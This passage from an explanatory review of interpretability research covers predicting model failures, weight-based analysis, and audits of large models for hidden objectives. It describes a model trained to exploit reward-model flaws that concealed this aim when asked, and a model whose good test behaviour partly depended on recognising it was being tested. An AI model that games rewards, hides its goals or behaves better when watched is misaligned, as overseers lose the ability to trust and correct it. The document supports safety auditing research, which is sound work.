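Huang and colleagues compared this with two kinds of earlier method. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer. The other is a probe, a simple classifier that learns from examples to recognise correct answers from the model's activations. On familiar price questions, a probe at the last token of the prompt had an AUC-ROC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. When the currency changed, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856. Here are the results for four of the ten shifted datasets:

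| Change to the inputs | Confidence (best version) | Probe at the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Recipients with names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Exam questions with a distraction added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Longer inputs about Harry Potter | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten, and it improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines.

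This is good evidence that knowledge of a mechanism can help under distribution shift. But the method needs the new input and must run the model several times for each answer it checks. It can flag a doubtful answer once a question has arrived, but developers cannot use it to predict before release which questions will cause trouble. It also needs an algorithm for the task. For the exam questions, which range from law to algebra, the researchers knew only the shared multiple-choice format.

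Correctness is also different from safety. A method that predicts whether answers are correct should give a high score to accurate instructions for making a poison. The experiment does not predict what harm a wrong answer would cause.

### Must a predictive feature be a cause?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. Li and colleagues disagree, pointing out that geneticists learn from correlations, such as the one between red hair and the effect of painkillers, without supposing that hair colour changes how a drug works. They take an instrumentalist view, judging a scientific concept by the predictions it supports rather than by whether it describes a real mechanism.

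The sign-matching heads show that a feature can predict a behaviour without helping to produce it, although disabling them does change the output. The heads in the question-forming networks are a clearer example because they have no measurable effect, but predictions based on them were correct for only four more of the 79 networks than a constant guess.

Another difference is that Li and colleagues compared many networks, while Huang and colleagues compared many answers from one network. When comparing networks, a by-product of learning a rule can be a useful marker if the next network was trained in a similar way. When comparing answers from one network, a correlation can fail when the inputs change, as seems to have happened to the probe when the currency changed from dollars to lira.

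An auditor usually has only one model, so the advice to look for causes is more useful. But the correlation of 0.24 shows that a causal test on familiar inputs isn't enough. Counterfactual simulation partly avoids this problem by testing the mechanism again on each new input, so it can't be used without that input.

### Working from the weights

Both studies ran their networks and recorded activations, so neither deduced behaviour from the weights alone. Li and colleagues found the link between heads and rules by counting networks, not by deriving it from the architecture. Gross and colleagues' compact proofs come closer to a deduction, but their networks had only 8,320 weights.

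One way to make weights easier to analyse is to change the architecture. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) and Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied bilinear layers, which have no ReLU. Such a layer computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where W and V are tables of weights and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. For example, a unit might compute (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), which equals x₁² − x₂². We can see at once that its output rises with the size of x₁ and falls with the size of x₂, whatever the input. In a larger layer, a standard technique called eigendecomposition finds the directions that contribute separately, as x₁ and x₂ do here.

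Pearce and colleagues used this technique on toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. From the weights alone, they detected overfitting, found small circuits in language models, and constructed adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network. In constructing these examples, they predicted failures that nobody had yet observed, which is a real but limited deduction about unfamiliar inputs. The analysis is simplest for one layer at a time, because one bilinear layer multiplies inputs in pairs, while a stack of ten can produce products of up to 1,024 factors.

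Another approach is to train networks with very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on computer code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

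One circuit controls whether a model closes a list in Python code with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding tokens, and writes two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In a context of ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly write a single bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model wrongly close a flat list with two brackets.

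Gao and colleagues found both errors in the full model. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Understanding the mechanism let the researchers predict specific failures on unfamiliar inputs, and an auditor would want to do the same for more serious behaviour.

However, the team found the bracket circuit by running the model on examples of the task and removing the parts it didn't need. The researchers are optimistic that someone could trace a simpler circuit, which closes quotation marks, without such examples. Its components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which the circuit uses. They think tracing the bracket circuit this way would be difficult, because its six main channels alone have 283 connections. Each circuit they studied by hand took a researcher about a day.

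*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of Pythia-70m, the ordinary model used for comparison. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ordinary ones.

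In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed an ordinary language model with four layers and 67 million weights, without changing its architecture. They wrote each of 24 weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces that each respond to one combination of activations and produce one pattern of output. The model used about 10,000 pieces in total, but on average only 205 mattered for any one token. The researchers could then change how the model predicts emotions by editing it by hand.

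Although the pieces are made of weights, Bushnaq and colleagues found them by running the model on text, so this isn't a deduction from the weights alone either. The description is also incomplete. With only the necessary pieces active, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. When they instead removed random amounts of the unnecessary pieces, it did about as well as the original had after 27%.

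In a tougher test, a program searched for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unnecessary pieces. After 20 search steps, the model's predictions still somewhat resembled the originals, but after 160 they were completely different. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such attack. Still, a developer worried about rare behaviour would want to know what the removed pieces do.

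### Audits of large models

For large models, the main question is whether access to internals helps people find problems they would otherwise miss. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a contest, now under way, to test this in mathematics. A program receives an olympiad problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model will still succeed when details of the problem change, such as the lengths of a triangle's sides. In early trials on a model with 8 billion weights, a probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures are uncertain by several percentage points, but they suggest that simple ways of reading internals are not enough for this task.

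Marks, Treutlein and colleagues came closer to a safety audit in an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first taught a language model about invented flaws in reward models (the programs that score answers during training), such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit many of these flaws. It also began to exploit flaws that this training had not rewarded, as if it had adopted the general aim of pleasing reward models, and it tended not to reveal this aim when asked.

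Four teams then looked for whatever was wrong with the model, without knowing how it had been trained. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data for suspicious documents. Four teams and one planted objective are also too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed.

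One of the tools in that audit was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers hoped these features would be the natural units for describing what a model is doing. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda reported disappointing results from practical tests. Ordinary probes on the activations detected harmful requests in unfamiliar data better than sparse autoencoder features did, and the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

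Other work found that the features are unstable. When Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data with different random seeds, only about 30% of the features were shared in one large example. The choice of data matters too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to web text.

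Lee and colleagues also explain why more stable features would not be enough. Suppose that in a translation model's training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. If a unit makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish, we cannot determine from its activity on that data whether it represents "doctor" or "man". Underspecification can therefore leave the meaning of a network's parts undetermined, as well as its behaviour.

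They propose that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. In their view, attention patterns meet none of them. That seems too harsh on prediction, because Li and colleagues used attention to predict the behaviour of networks trained with new settings, though only in small networks with a known pair of rules.

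Developers have nevertheless begun to use internals in their safety assessments. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 describes a search for internal representations indicating that the model recognised artificial test scenarios. When researchers suppressed some of these representations and repeated the tests, misbehaviour became more common in some cases, although Anthropic reported that the model still compared well with its predecessors. In 2022, a commenter on *The limited upside of interpretability* had considered a similar example unrealistically optimistic.

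The result suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that it was being tested. This would have been hard to show with behavioural tests alone. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they could not be sure that they had suppressed every relevant representation or left everything else intact.

### How much to expect

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that studying internals will not, on its own, establish with high reliability that an advanced model is safe. Current methods capture only part of what happens in a model. They might find a sign of deception, but failing to find one is weak evidence of honesty, because the deception may be in the part they miss. He thinks behavioural testing also has serious limits, and that developers should combine several imperfect methods.

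The benefit of combining behavioural tests with an examination of internals depends on whether both methods miss the same dangerous models. Suppose the examination of internals misses 20% of dangerous models and the behavioural tests miss 10%. If the failures are independent, only 2% of dangerous models pass both. If the examination also misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, the combination still misses 10%. Examining internals is therefore most valuable when it reveals what behavioural tests cannot, such as signs that a model recognises a test.

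Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he compares the aim of interpretability to a brain scan that would reveal problems such as a tendency to lie, and sets a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the task by training a sparse model to match a frontier model only on a narrow subject, such as deception or refusal, so that researchers needn't explain the whole frontier model. They have tried this kind of matching on small models with simple coding tasks. But they concede that capable models may do complex things in ways no simple description can capture.

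Nanda and Amodei disagree less than they seem to, because a method could detect most problems and still be unable to show that a particular model has none. Developers could measure how often a method detects problems by planting different hidden objectives in many models and counting how many the auditors find. If auditors found the objective in all of 20 independent trials, we could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 14% of objectives of that kind. An objective that arose by itself in training might be harder to find than a planted one.
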